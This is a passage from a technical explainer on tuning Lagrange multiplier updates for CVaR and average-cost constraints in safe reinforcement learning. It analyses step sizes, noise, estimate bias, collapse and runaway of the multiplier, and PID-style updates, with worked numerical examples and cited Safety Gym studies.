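So far b has been the same for both kinds of limit. But in the exponential example, the CVaR is 4 times the average cost. If the costs stay exponential as the policy changes, any change in behaviour moves the CVaR 4 times as much as it moves the average. That alone would raise b from 1 to 4. λ also now multiplies the gradient of the CVaR, which is 4 times as large, so the policy may move 4 times as far per unit of λ. Then b would be 16, which is Platt and Barr's k² with k = 4. PPO's clipping and its usual rescaling of advantages restrict how far the policy moves, so b is probably between 4 and 16.

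For small steps, both the speed of correction and the jitter depend on b and K_I only through their product. A stronger response therefore lowers the K_I needed for a given product but does not improve the trade-off between speed and jitter. A looser target for the jitter does improve it. If the limit is 40 instead of 10, the same percentage variation is 4 times as large in absolute terms. The noise relative to the limit is only 1.4 times as large for CVaR, and the square of 1.4 is about 2.

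| b for CVaR | Jitter to match | Reduction in bK_I | Reduction in K_I |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Same absolute size | 32 times | 32 times |
| 4 | Same absolute size | 32 times | 128 times |
| 4 | Same percentage of the limit | 2 times | 8 times |
| 16 | Same percentage of the limit | 2 times | 32 times |

K_I falls by a factor of 32 at both b = 1 and b = 16. This makes the correction 32 times slower at b = 1 but only twice as slow at b = 16.

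Reusing a step size chosen for an average-cost constraint is riskier when b is large. With b = 16 and K_I = 0.0025, the loop oscillates with a period of 31 iterations, and the CVaR has a standard deviation of 7.3. With K_I = 0.01, bK_I is 0.16, which exceeds a, so the oscillations grow.

A designer can estimate b/a by training several policies with λ frozen at different values and comparing their final costs. The slope of cost against λ near the limit is −b/a. *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez et al., 2025) reports such curves for average cost on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, using 25 values of λ from 0.1 to 10, with 10 random seeds for each. The curves differ substantially between tasks in scale and shape, and the slope changes along each curve. A step size that suits one limit can therefore be wrong for another limit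 on the same task.

A full sweep is expensive. Spoor and colleagues report about 23 CPU core-hours per run, so the 250 runs for one task take around 5,750. Two or three values near the expected λ would give a rough slope. The fraction a comes from changing λ partway through a run and timing how long the cost takes to settle. In the model, the largest step that avoids oscillation is then

K_I = a²/(4b),

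and substituting it into the noise formula gives a jitter of σ√(a/8). With a = 0.1 this is 11 percent of σ, whatever the value of b. If that is too much, K_I has to come down further or the constraint signal has to become less noisy.

### What the convergence theorem covers

Another solution, from theory, is to shrink the steps during training. The proof by Chow and colleagues covers a CVaR limit and uses three step sizes in iteration k: ζ₃(k) for the threshold η, ζ₂(k) for the policy and ζ₁(k) for λ. These step sizes must satisfy three conditions.

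- The sum of each step size over all iterations is infinite. Otherwise a variable that starts far from its target might never reach it.
- The sum of the squared step sizes is finite, so the total effect of the noise is limited and eventually dies out.
- The ratios ζ₁/ζ₂ and ζ₂/ζ₃ both tend to zero. The threshold then has time to settle for each policy, and the policy has time to settle for each λ.

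One schedule that qualifies is k^(−0.6) for the threshold, k^(−0.8) for the policy and 1/k for λ. The separation between step sizes that the proof relies on develops slowly. After 1,000 iterations, the step for λ is about a quarter of the step for the policy, and after a million it is about 6 percent.

The theorem guarantees convergence with probability one. The proof first shows that the noisy updates eventually follow a set of differential equations, one for each speed. It then shows that these equations are stable near their resting point, using the Lagrangian as an energy function. That point is a local saddle point of the Lagrangian, so its policy is a local optimum of the constrained problem. Chow and colleagues assume finite sets of states and actions, episodes of bounded length and at least one policy strictly below the limit. They also need projections that keep all three variables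 in bounded ranges.

A fixed K_I violates the second condition because the sum of its squares is infinite. In the two-variable model, this causes jitter that never goes away. If the policy's step size is also fixed, the ratio of the two step sizes stays constant and the third condition fails too. A small constant ratio can still prevent oscillation, as it does in the model when bK_I is below a²/4, but the theorem no longer applies. Deep reinforcement learning departs from the proof in other ways. Robots such as those in Safety Gym have continuous states and actions, and PPO takes many clipped gradient steps on each batch, whereas Chow and colleagues take one.

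Practitioners have reason to keep the step sizes fixed. With ζ₁ = 1/k, the step size for λ at iteration 500 is 1/500 of its first value. If the reward part of the objective is still changing the policy by then, λ would adapt too slowly.

For average cost, there is a bound that does cover a fixed step. Chen, Onyejizu and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, consider the best penalized objective value that any multiplier could reach, and bound how far the best λ of the first K iterations falls short of it. With a step size ζ, a starting value λ₀ and a best value λ*, the shortfall is at most

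(λ₀ − λ*)²/(2ζK) + (ζ/2)(B/(1 − γ) + d)² + average policy error.

B is the largest cost of a single step and γ is the discount factor, which gives later costs less weight. The first term shrinks as training continues, but the second does not, and it grows with ζ. With B = 1, γ = 0.99, d = 25, ζ = 0.01 and a λ that starts 2 below its best value, the first term is 0.4 after 500 iterations and the second is 78. Such large values make the bound a poor guide for choosing a step size, but its structure agrees with the noise formula. Chen and colleagues also prove that the cost averaged over all iterations ends up at or below the limit. This still allows long swings above the limit if equally long swings below it cancel them out.

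### Library defaults and Adam

The step sizes in common software differ in kind as well as in size.

| Software or experiment | Step size for λ | How the code applies it | Change in λ from a first violation of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafePO | 0.035 | Adam | about 0.035 |
| FSRL | 0.0005 (integral part) | Directly to the violation | 0.003 |
| Spoor and colleagues, PID runs | 0.0001 (integral part) | Directly to the violation | 0.0006 |

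FSRL, a library for fast safe reinforcement learning, uses a default rule that adds proportional and derivative terms to the integral term. The last column omits those two added terms. In OmniSafe, the user's configuration sets both the learning rate and the optimizer, which can be any PyTorch optimizer. Spoor and colleagues ran OmniSafe's PPO-Lagrangian with a rate of 0.035 and describe the rule as plain gradient ascent. The configured optimizer may have been a different one, so anyone repeating their runs would need to check that setting.

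Adam changes the trade-off between noise and speed because it divides each step by the root mean square of past violations. When the cost has settled near the limit, the measured violations are mostly noise, and a rate of 0.035 gives an effective K_I of 0.035/2.2 = 0.016 for the average cost and 0.035/12.6 = 0.0028 for the CVaR. Adam therefore makes K_I 5.6 times smaller for the CVaR without retuning. Equal jitter requires K_I to be 32 times smaller, so the designer still has to lower the rate by another factor of 5.6. If the rate stays the same, the cost jitters about 2.4 times as much with the CVaR as with the average cost, compared with 5.6 times as much under a plain rule with a fixed small K_I.

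This adjustment has drawbacks. With its usual settings, Adam averages squared violations over roughly the last 1,000 iterations, which is longer than many training runs. Large violations early in training therefore keep the steps small for hundreds of iterations.

Adam also replaces the current violation with a running average that keeps 90 percent of its old value in each iteration. SafePO uses Adam for smoothness, according to its documentation, but the averaging delays the response. In the two-variable model with a constant divisor, the averaging lowers the largest stable K_I from 0.1 to 0.019, only just above the effective value of 0.016 for the average cost. Growing swings would enlarge the divisor and shrink the steps, so the multiplier would probably keep oscillating rather than diverge. Sohrabi (2024) likewise argues in *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained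 Optimization* that momentum methods, which average past gradients in this way, cannot fix the shortcomings of the basic update.

### Adapting the policy's step instead

The values of a and b can also drift as λ changes. Chen and colleagues trained PPO-Lagrangian with λ frozen at 1 and at 5 on a task where a simulated car has to drive fast. The better policy learning rate was 0.0006 at λ = 1 and 0.0003 at λ = 5. A larger λ makes the combined objective steeper and more curved, so the same rate produces bigger and less stable policy updates.

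Their method therefore lowers the policy's learning rate as λ rises. They derive two rules by minimizing bounds on the policy error, assuming that the Lagrangian is strongly convex (bowl-shaped, with one minimum). They acknowledge that this assumption is generally false in reinforcement learning. The practical versions of the rules are H₁/(λ + H₂) and H₁′/(λ + H₂′)², where the user sets the constants. With their values of H₁ = 0.001 and H₂ = 3, the first rule gives a learning rate of 0.00025 at λ = 1 and 0.000125 at λ = 5.

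In the two-variable model, a is roughly the policy's learning rate times the curvature of the Lagrangian. Lowering the learning rate as the curvature grows keeps a about constant while b falls, which makes oscillation less likely. The step size for λ stays constant in their theory.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on four tasks with a limit of 10 on average cost, using five seeds and comparing it with four constant learning rates. With PPO, both adaptive rules beat every constant rate on two tasks and roughly matched the best one on the other two. They then scaled the learning rates on the car task by factors from 0.2 to 4. Across the eight settings, the average return was 514 with a standard deviation of 41 for constant rates, and 531 with a standard deviation of 15 for the second adaptive rule, so the method made reward less sensitive to tuning. It did not make the policies safer.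 By mean cost, constant rates met the limit in five of the eight settings, the first adaptive rule in four and the second in five. These experiments updated λ with FSRL's default PID rule, so they do not show how the adaptive rates would work with a purely integral update.

Spoor and colleagues' more recent benchmark keeps the policy's learning rate at 0.0003 and compares ways of setting λ. With OmniSafe's PPO-Lagrangian and a limit of 25, training ended with average costs of 19.9, 25.5, 26.7 and 25.4 on the four navigation tasks. So a fixed step size can hold the average cost fairly close to its limit on several tasks without being tuned for each one.

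The same benchmark shows the risk of a very small step, which barely moves λ and so makes it act almost like a fixed penalty. Spoor and colleagues also trained policies with λ frozen at the value their curves indicated for each limit. On the four velocity tasks with a limit of 400, the standard deviations of these policies' final costs across seeds were 199, 319, 428 and 296. They were 35, 59, 191 and 163 when PPO-Lagrangian adjusted λ during training. A responsive λ can therefore correct much of the variation between seeds, and a step 32 times smaller would correct less of it.

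## How biased estimates and empty tails mislead the multiplier

If the CVaR estimate is too low on average, the integral update settles on a policy whose true CVaR is above the limit, and a smaller step size doesn't help. The problem is worst when high-cost episodes are so rare that most batches contain none.

### From a biased estimate to a lasting violation

As long as λ stays above zero, its total change from the starting value λ₀ gives the average measured violation over T iterations:

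(λ_T − λ₀) / (K_I T).

If λ stays within a bounded range, the average measured violation approaches zero as training continues. With K_I = 0.01 and 500 iterations, a rise in λ from 0.4 to 2 corresponds to an average violation of only 0.32. The run must be long enough for the step size, however. At the step size of 0.000031 from the previous section, the same rise over 500 iterations would require an average violation of 103.

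Let B be the average error of the estimate, which is negative if the estimate is too low. When the average estimate equals the limit d, the true CVaR is d − B, so an estimate that is 4 too low on average leaves the true CVaR 4 above the limit. This result does not depend on K_I, so tuning K_I cannot remove the error.

In the exponential example with 20 episodes per batch, the sorted estimate averages 90 percent of the true CVaR, so with a limit of 40 the policy would settle at a true CVaR of 44.4. A threshold taken from the previous batch makes the estimate about 13 percent too high, so the policy would settle at 35.5 and give up some reward unnecessarily.

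The effect of a biased estimate on λ depends on how strongly the cost responds to λ. In the two-variable model, one unit of λ eventually changes the cost by 10, so a bias of −4 lowers the value at which λ settles by 0.4. This leaves most of the penalty in place if the correct value is 2, but reduces λ to zero if the correct value is 0.4.

### A policy that fails once in 50 episodes

In an illustrative model, one episode in 50 costs 100 and the rest cost nothing. With ε = 0.05, the worst 5 percent of episodes consist of the 2 percent that cost 100 and another 3 percent that cost nothing. The true CVaR is therefore 0.02 × 100/0.05 = 40, above the limit of 30.

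With 20 episodes per batch, the estimate is the cost of the worst episode, which is 100 if the batch contains a costly episode and 0 otherwise. The probability that a batch contains none is 0.98²⁰, or about 67 percent. The average estimate is 33.2, below the true CVaR of 40, and no batch gives an estimate near 40.

The average estimate is still above the limit, so λ drifts upward, but only a third as fast as it would with an unbiased estimate. At K_I = 0.01 the drift is 0.032 per iteration, while the random change in each iteration has a standard deviation of 0.47. If the policy did not change, the total drift would take about 210 iterations to equal the standard deviation of the accumulated noise.

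As λ rises, the policy should make costly episodes rarer. Let p be their probability. The drift stops when the average estimate equals the limit:

100 × (1 − (1 − p)²⁰) = 30.

The solution is p = 0.0177, or one episode in 57, which gives a true CVaR of 35.4. Meeting the limit requires p = 0.015, or one in 67. Between these two values, λ falls on average even though the policy violates the limit. At a true CVaR of 33, for example, the average estimate is 28.3.

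The batch size has a large effect on this balance point:

| Episodes per batch | Batches with no costly episode | Average estimate when true CVaR is 40 | True CVaR at which the drift stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | 18.3 | 70.1 |
| 20 | 67% | 33.2 | 35.4 |
| 30 | 55% | 34.3 | 34.2 |
| 60 | 30% | 38.6 | 30.5 |
| 200 | 2% | 40.0 | 30.0 |

With 10 episodes per batch, the policy's CVaR could reach 70 before λ tended to rise. With 60, the bias almost disappears, although 30 percent of batches from the original policy would still contain no costly episode.

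### Collapse during a run of empty batches

The average drift doesn't show how much λ changes from one batch to the next. At K_I = 0.01, a batch without a costly episode lowers λ by 0.30 and a batch with one raises it by 0.70. The table shows how λ changes, starting from 1, with the true CVaR held at 40.

| Batch | CVaR estimate | Measured violation | λ after the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −30 | 0.70 |
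| 2 | 0 | −30 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0 | −30 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0 | −30 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | −30 | 0 |
| 6 | 100 | 70 | 0.70 |
| 7 | 0 | −30 | 0.40 |

By the fourth batch, the multiplier λ has fallen to zero, even though the true CVaR is 10 above the limit. This is not unusual, because after any batch with a costly episode, there is a 20 percent chance that the next four batches contain none.

In real training the policy would also change. At λ = 0, PPO trains on reward alone, which may make costly episodes more common. If their frequency doubled to one in 25, the true CVaR would be 80, but 44 percent of batches would still contain no costly episodes.

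The jump in the sixth batch can also come too late to affect the policy. If the code updates the policy before λ, it processes the costly episode at λ = 0 and ignores the cost. It then raises λ to 0.70, but the next batch has a 67 percent chance of containing no cost to penalize. If the code updates λ first, it penalizes the costly episode at λ = 0.70. A learned cost critic reduces this difference because it can predict costs even in a batch that has none.

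The floor at zero slightly offsets the low bias. Without the floor, λ would have fallen from 0.10 to −0.20 in the fourth batch. The floor added back 0.20, which has the same effect as raising that batch's estimate by 20. If this happened once in 20 iterations, the average estimate would settle at 29 instead of 30, and the true CVaR at 34.0 instead of 35.4.

Swings in the policy have the opposite effect. Suppose the true CVaR is 10 in half the iterations and 69 in the other half. The estimates average 9.5 and 50.5 in the two halves, or 30 overall, so λ has no overall drift. But the true CVaR averages 39.5, well above the balance point for a steady policy. This happens because a batch of 20 gives the same estimate whether it contains one costly episode or several.

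*Learning When to Act* (2026) reports a possible example of collapse with a different kind of constraint. It tests a reinforcement-learning controller on a simulated pendulum, with a 1 percent limit on predicted safety violations and a multiplier kept between zero and a cap. Actual violations rose from 8 percent to 43 percent in the final model, and the multiplier did not work reliably across random seeds. The standard deviation of 49 percentage points suggests that some runs stayed safe while others failed almost completely. The experiment did not test why the multiplier failed, so empty batches are only one possible explanation.

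### Runaway when the limit is out of reach

The opposite failure is runaway, where λ keeps growing because no policy the agent can learn has an estimate as low as the limit. Suppose the limit is 30 and the safest policy the agent can find has a true CVaR of 27. If the estimate is 5 too high, it averages 32, and λ rises by 0.02 per iteration at K_I = 0.01 even though the policy meets the limit. λ also keeps growing under an accurate estimate if no policy the agent can learn meets the limit. If the lowest CVaR the agent could reach were 40, λ would rise by 0.10 per iteration and gain 50 in 500 iterations, leaving reward with almost no influence on the policy.

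In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) found this kind of trade-off on the Goal task with the Point robot. They defined the tail as the worst 10 percent of episodes and set the limit at 25. One group of methods updated λ from the CVaR of the ten most recent episodes, which is the cost of the worst one. Three other groups used a critic that predicts the distribution of future costs, a running safety budget in the state, or a prediction of which states are safe. As the penalties grew stronger, return fell toward zero, but the CVaR stayed above about 130. With a CVaR that high, an integral update with K_I = 0.01 would add at least about 1.05 to λ each time.

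None of the 17 policies that Tetteh and Fleming evaluated on this task met the limit. On the Button task, the two groups they tested had near-zero returns and CVaRs of 200 to 420. Another method might find a safer policy, so these results don't prove that the limit is unreachable. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the hazards may lie in places the robot has to cross, but they did not isolate the cause. In the first group, λ also multiplied a critic's prediction of average cost, so a larger λ did not directly target the worst episodes. That cannot fully explain the failures, because the methods with a distributional critic failed too.

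The same limit was reachable on several running tasks. On HalfCheetah, where a simulated two-legged robot has to run below a speed limit, Tetteh and Fleming's own method reached a CVaR of 0 and a return of 2,868 with λ fixed at 25. They chose fixed multipliers after trying an adjustable one in a single run on the four-legged Ant robot, which ended with a return of −628 and a CVaR of 6.1. Three runs with λ fixed at 20 averaged a return of 2,656 and a CVaR of 0.9. A multiplier that had risen too far could explain the poor return, but one run is weak evidence.

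### Small errors near the limit

Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, argue that cost estimates need to be more accurate than reward estimates. An agent can improve its reward with inaccurate predictions as long as they rank the actions correctly, but the update of λ compares the estimated cost with a fixed limit. If the true cost is just below the limit and the estimate is just above it, λ rises when it should fall.

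In the extreme case of a fixed policy, the best λ is infinite when the estimated cost is above the limit and zero when it is below. In *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Song and colleagues (2026) derive the same result for a capped multiplier, which switches between zero and the cap. They point out that the switching happens even with exact cost estimates.

The integral update is less abrupt because it moves λ in proportion to the violation. At K_I = 0.01, an error of 1 in the estimate changes the step by only 0.01, but a constant error of 1 eventually produces a violation of 1. Estimation errors matter more for CVaR because individual errors are so large. In the rare-event example, 67 percent of batches lower λ when the true CVaR is 40. If costly episodes are half as common and the true CVaR is 20, 18 percent of batches still raise λ by 0.70.

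Wu and colleagues studied a different source of bias. Their method is off-policy (it reuses experience from earlier policies) and relies on a critic to predict costs. When λ is positive, the policy favors actions with low predicted costs, so it tends to pick actions whose costs the critic underestimates. Suppose two actions both have a true cost of 10, and each prediction is independently equally likely to be 2 too high or 2 too low. The lower of the two predictions is 8 three times in four and 12 otherwise, for an average of 9.

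Gao, Ding and colleagues later found the same bias in methods that do not reuse old experience (*Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, 2025). In both constrained policy optimization and a Lagrangian method with a PID update, the critics predicted lower costs than the average over 1,000 episodes.

An algorithm can keep the critic's errors out of the multiplier update by using measured costs. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) updates the multiplier using the CVaR of recent episodes' costs, but its policy update still uses a critic. The CVaR estimate remains biased when there are too few episodes in the tail.

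### Would a conservative estimate correct the bias?

To counter the critic's bias, Wu and colleagues trained four or six cost critics on the same data from different starting weights. Their conservative estimate is

average prediction + k × standard deviation of the predictions.

They used k = 0.5 on all but one task. If four critics predict 20, 24, 26 and 30, the average is 25 and the standard deviation is 3.6, so the conservative estimate is 25 + 0.5 × 3.6 = 26.8. With a limit of 26, updating with the average would lower λ, but updating with the conservative estimate would raise it.

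They combined this with an augmented Lagrangian, which adds a penalty on the squared violation. In the policy update, the effective multiplier becomes

max(0, λ + c × (conservative estimate − d)),

where c is a positive constant. With λ = 0.40 and c = 10, an estimate 0.02 above the limit raises the effective multiplier to 0.60, and an estimate 0.04 below it lowers the multiplier to zero. The stored λ still follows the integral update. Wu and colleagues extended Platt and Barr's energy argument to show that a large enough c reduces oscillation near a locally optimal policy.

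The experiments covered five Safety Gym tasks and four running tasks, with average-cost limits and six random seeds. The method reached rewards similar to those of on-policy methods in far fewer environment steps. Without the conservative term (k = 0), violations increased, and the policy never settled within the limit on two of the three tasks in that comparison. Without the squared penalty (c = 0), performance oscillated severely. Large values of either constant made reward grow more slowly. In a four-week test on an advertising platform, the method had the lowest violation rate in the last week, at 17.3 percent compared with 19.5 to 23.1 percent for the alternatives.

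These results show that a conservative estimate can help when critics underestimate average costs, but not that it would correct a CVaR estimate from a small batch. The correction depends on disagreement among the critics, and critics that have seen no costly episodes may all predict low costs. Wu and colleagues observed something similar on one of the Button tasks, where the conservative estimate was not above the true cost early in training. They attributed this to costs being rare in that task.

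The correction has the same weakness in the rare-event example if it is computed from the batch itself. Suppose the algorithm measures uncertainty by bootstrapping. Resampling a batch with no costly episode never produces one, so the standard deviation is zero and the correction does nothing. A batch with one costly episode has a bootstrap standard deviation of 48, so adding 0.33 standard deviations raises the estimate from 100 to 116. This moves the balance point to the intended CVaR of 30, but only by making the jumps in λ larger, and a run of empty batches still lowers λ as fast as before.

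The right correction also depends on the shape of the cost distribution. Kim and Hardy's bootstrap correction works well on average in the exponential example but overcorrects in the rare-event example, where the true CVaR settles at 25.4.

A simpler approach is to train with a stricter limit. In the rare-event example, a limit of 26.1 on the estimate would hold the true CVaR at 30. Tetteh and Fleming tried a version of this with average-cost methods. They trained with limits of 25, 10 and 5, then checked whether the CVaR was at most 25. An off-policy Lagrangian method met this condition on HalfCheetah with a training limit of 10 and on Hopper, a one-legged robot, with a limit of 5. PPO-Lagrangian met it on Hopper with a limit of 5, but not on HalfCheetah with any of the three. These results show that the approach can work, but each comes from a single seed, so they don't show how reliable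 it is.

Adding a larger constant to the cost estimate does not always make training safer. Gao and colleagues tried adding 3, 5 and 15 to the critic's cost estimates. All three reduced performance, and adding 5 led to more violations than adding 3, probably because a uniform addition does not help the agent tell dangerous states from safe ones. Their own method adds cost only near states where the agent has previously incurred it.

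*Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) addresses the shortage of tail data more directly. It fits a generalized Pareto distribution, a standard model for values above a high threshold, to the largest costs. It also reuses extreme samples from earlier policies, weighted to account for how the policy has changed. These samples can fill an empty tail only if the agent has already encountered the costly event.

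### A limit that moves with the policy

The limit has been a fixed number so far, but CVaR-Proximal-Policy-Optimization (CPPO) also estimates it from training data. Ying, Zhou and colleagues (2022) introduced CPPO in *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning via Constraining Conditional Value-at-Risk*. It has no separate safety cost and instead requires the average return of the worst episodes to stay above a level β. Because returns improve during training, Ying and colleagues considered a fixed β unreasonable, so they reset it in each iteration to the average return of the worst K of the N episodes in the previous batch. They chose K/N to be larger than the tail fraction in the constraint.

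This choice makes a steady policy appear to violate the constraint, because the worst 5 percent of episodes are at least as bad on average as the worst 10 percent. Suppose ε is 0.05, each batch has 20 episodes and the limit is the average cost of the two worst episodes in the previous batch. In the exponential example, the CVaR estimate averages 36.0 and the limit averages 31.0, so the measured violation averages 5. With K_I = 0.01, λ rises by 25 over 500 iterations.

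Making the policy safer doesn't solve the problem, because the limit falls along with the costs. If all costs halved and then stayed constant, the average violation would be 2.5. To keep the violation at zero, costs would have to fall by about 14 percent in every iteration. The rule rewards continual improvement instead of holding risk at a chosen level.

If the limit and the estimate used the same tail fraction, the upward drift would disappear, but so would control over the level of risk. Each measured violation would be the current estimate minus the previous one. When these differences are added up, all the intermediate estimates cancel:

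λ_T = λ₀ + K_I × (latest estimate − first estimate).

This holds as long as λ stays above zero. A policy could then remain at a high CVaR indefinitely without λ increasing further.

In the rare-event example, CPPO's type of limit keeps λ from collapsing during a run of empty batches but can cause runaway growth. Two empty batches in a row give an estimate of 0 and a limit of 0, so λ stays the same. A costly episode then raises λ by 1.00. If the next batch is empty, the limit is 50 and λ falls by 0.50. Each isolated costly episode therefore raises λ by a net 0.50.

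Ying and colleagues do not report the path of λ or the CVaR of the trained policies, so their experiments cannot confirm this drift. They report that CPPO had higher average returns than ordinary PPO on all five simulated robot tasks, with ten seeds each (3,145 versus 2,726 on Hopper, for example). A growing λ may do less harm in CPPO because the penalty applies to low returns, so reducing the penalty can also raise the average return. If the constraint were on a separate safety cost, a growing λ would push the agent to sacrifice reward.

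A designer who wants a new policy to be no riskier than an existing one could instead measure the existing policy's CVaR once and use the result as a fixed limit. A single batch of 20 is a poor basis for this, because the error in its estimate would bias the updates to λ for the whole run.

Averaging the estimates from many batches of 20 would give a limit of 36.0. If training used the same batch size and the costs remained exponential, the limit and the constraint signal would be biased low by the same amount, and the true CVaR would settle at 40. But if training produced a policy with rare costs of 100, as in the one-in-50 example, the estimate would average 36.0 at a true CVaR of 44.1. The multiplier can hold the average estimate at the limit, but it cannot correct for a change in the relationship between the estimate and the true CVaR.

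## Adding proportional and derivative terms to the update

The integral update responds only to the running total of violations. Stooke and colleagues added a proportional term, which responds to the size of the current violation, and a derivative term, which responds to how fast the cost is rising, as in a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller. Both terms react to individual estimates, which helps when the estimates are accurate, but a CVaR estimate is often based on one or two episodes.

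### The PID update line by line

The designer chooses three gains, K_P, K_I and K_D, none of them negative. The algorithm stores a running sum I and the previous cost J_prev, both starting at zero. In each iteration it receives a cost estimate J_C and takes five steps:

1. Compute the violation: Δ = J_C − d.
2. Compute the rise in cost since the last iteration: ∂ = max(0, J_C − J_prev).
3. Update the running sum: I ← max(0, I + Δ).
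4. Set the multiplier: λ = max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D ∂).
5. Store J_C as J_prev.

The policy update then uses the new λ. If K_P and K_D are zero, the rule is the integral update with λ starting at zero. The floor in step 3 keeps the sum from going negative while the policy is below the limit. Without the floor, a later violation would have to cancel the stored negative sum before λ could rise. Step 2 ignores falling costs, so the derivative term can raise λ but never lower it.

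Suppose this rule uses CVaR estimates with a limit of 40, K_P = 0.1, K_I = 0.01 and K_D = 0.1. The sum of violations is 60 and the last estimate was 40. If the next estimate is 52, the violation and the rise are both 12, the sum becomes 72, and λ is 1.2 + 0.72 + 1.2 = 3.12. If the following estimate is 31, the sum falls to 63 and the derivative term is zero because the estimate fell. The three terms then add up to −0.9 + 0.63 + 0 = −0.27, so λ is set to zero. The integral term alone would have given 0.72 and then 0.63. Both estimates are within one standard deviation of the limit in the exponential example with 20 episodes (12.6), so noise alone could cause this swing.

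If J_prev starts at zero, ∂ equals the entire cost estimate in the first iteration. For an untrained policy with a CVaR estimate of 200, the derivative term alone would make λ at least 20. Initializing J_prev to the first estimate avoids this.

### Why the proportional term reduces oscillation

In the continuous version of the problem, adding a proportional term with strength β changes the equation for λ to

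dλ/dt = α g + β dg/dt.

The violation g changes only because x moves, so dg/dt is the product of ∇g and dx/dt. Substituting this into the oscillator equation from Platt and Barr's analysis gives

d²x/dt² + (A + β ∇g ∇gᵀ) dx/dt + α g ∇g = 0.

The pull toward the constraint is unchanged, but the friction is stronger. For motion in a direction v, the extra friction is β(∇g · v)², which is never negative. It resists only motion that changes the cost. It is zero when x stops moving, so the method has the same resting points as before.

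The squared penalty that Wu and colleagues used has a similar effect. With strength c, it adds c ∇g ∇gᵀ + c g ∇²g to the friction. The second term depends on the curvature of the constraint and can be negative, which would weaken the friction. Stooke and colleagues avoid this term and change only the update rule for λ, not the policy's objective.

In their equations, the derivative term resembles extra mass more than extra friction, because it makes x slower to accelerate in directions that change the cost. It also adds a force that depends on the constraint's curvature. They describe this as predictive but warn that it may cause instability, and they leave a rigorous analysis of all the terms to future work.

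The benefit of the proportional term also appears in the two-variable model, where a = 0.1 and b = 1. Let the policy respond to the integral part from earlier readings plus K_P times the current one. The fraction of the violation that disappears in each iteration then rises from a to a + bK_P, and the largest K_I without oscillation becomes

(a + bK_P)² / (4b).

With K_P = 0.1, this limit rises from 0.0025 to 0.01, and at the largest step an error halves in 7 iterations instead of 14. (The limit is 0.011 if the current violation is added to the sum first, as in step 3.)

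In the earlier example, the cost starts 20 above the limit and the required λ is 2. The proportional part is 0.1 × 20 = 2, so λ is correct immediately. The gap between the cost and the limit then shrinks by 10 percent per iteration. As the proportional part shrinks, the integral part grows by the same amount, so λ stays at 2. The cost never falls below the limit, whereas the integral update with the same K_I overshot. The two changes cancel exactly only because K_I/K_P equals a, and a designer would have to estimate a.

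The integral term is still necessary. With only the proportional term and K_P = 0.1, the cost would settle 10 above the limit, where λ = 0.1 × 10 = 1.

### The Safety Gym experiments

Stooke and colleagues tested the method on four Safety Gym tasks with limits on average cost. They tried values of K_I including 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻¹, with K_P at 0, 0.25 or 1, and averaged each setting over four runs. They measured safety during training by summing max(0, average cost − limit) over all iterations, so costs below the limit do not offset costs above it. An agent that spends 100 iterations at 10 above the limit and 100 at 10 below scores 1,000, even though its average cost over those 200 iterations equals the limit.

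With the integral term alone, costs overshot or oscillated on most tasks. Adding the proportional term reduced most oscillations to the level of the noise for K_I above 10⁻⁴. For K_I below 10⁻¹, returns stayed relatively high and the cumulative violation fell on all four tasks. Above 10⁻¹, the integral term dominated and the proportional term made little difference.

Raising K_I without a proportional term also removed the oscillations, but it lowered the return. On the Button task with the four-legged Doggo robot and a limit of 200, an integral update with K_I = 10⁻¹ controlled the cost but earned less reward than a proportional-integral update with K_I = 10⁻³. The cost's share of the training objective, λ/(1 + λ), explains the difference. With the integral update, this share jumped between its extremes during the first 500 iterations, so the agent kept switching between learning about reward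 and learning about cost. The proportional-integral update held the share fairly steady.

Oscillation disappears at high K_I, unlike in the two-variable model, where a large enough step makes the swings grow. One likely reason is that λ/(1 + λ) cannot exceed 1, so increasing λ has little effect once it is already large. The code also updates λ before the policy, which removes an iteration of delay.

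The derivative term removed the overshoot on the same Button task, both with and without the proportional term. In two further tests, the experimenters raised the limit partway through training, from 10 to 35 on a Point task and from 50 to 100 on a Car task. With the derivative term, the cost rose more gradually toward the new limit. This could help someone who wants time to intervene before an agent becomes riskier.

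Two details of the setup affect how well the gains transfer. First, the settings scale costs by 1/10, so if the controller receives the scaled cost, K_P = 1 is equivalent to 0.1 per unit of unscaled cost. Second, the batches were short, with 104 copies of the environment running for 128 steps each. On average, about 13 episodes of 1,000 steps finish per iteration. Each episode lasts for about eight iterations, so its cost partly reflects older policies. With ε = 0.05, the tail of a 13-episode batch contains about two-thirds of an episode.

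### Tail noise in the proportional term

The proportional term multiplies each reading's error by K_P and puts the result directly into λ. In the exponential example with 20 episodes, K_P = 0.1 gives λ a standard deviation of 0.22 for an average-cost limit and 1.26 for a CVaR limit. The table compares three settings of the two-variable model under CVaR noise with a standard deviation of 12.6.

| K_P | K_I | Iterations to halve an error | Jitter in cost | Jitter in λ |
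|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0025 | 14 | 1.4 | 0.16 |
| 0 | 0.01 | 15, with oscillation | 3.0 | 0.42 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 7 | 2.9 | 1.26 |

The proportional term makes the correction twice as fast as the fastest integral update that does not oscillate. The jitter in the cost doubles, and the jitter in λ becomes eight times as large. The cost is less affected because the policy responds slowly and averages out many of the rapid changes in λ. The model leaves out the harm these changes could do to learning, which Stooke and colleagues gave as the reason for the lower returns with a fast integral term.

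A stronger response to λ doesn't solve the problem. If b were 16, a K_P of 0.00625 would provide the same damping, and the jitter in λ would fall to 0.08. But the λ needed to remove a violation of 20 would also fall, from 2 to 0.125, so the jitter would still be 63 percent of the required value.

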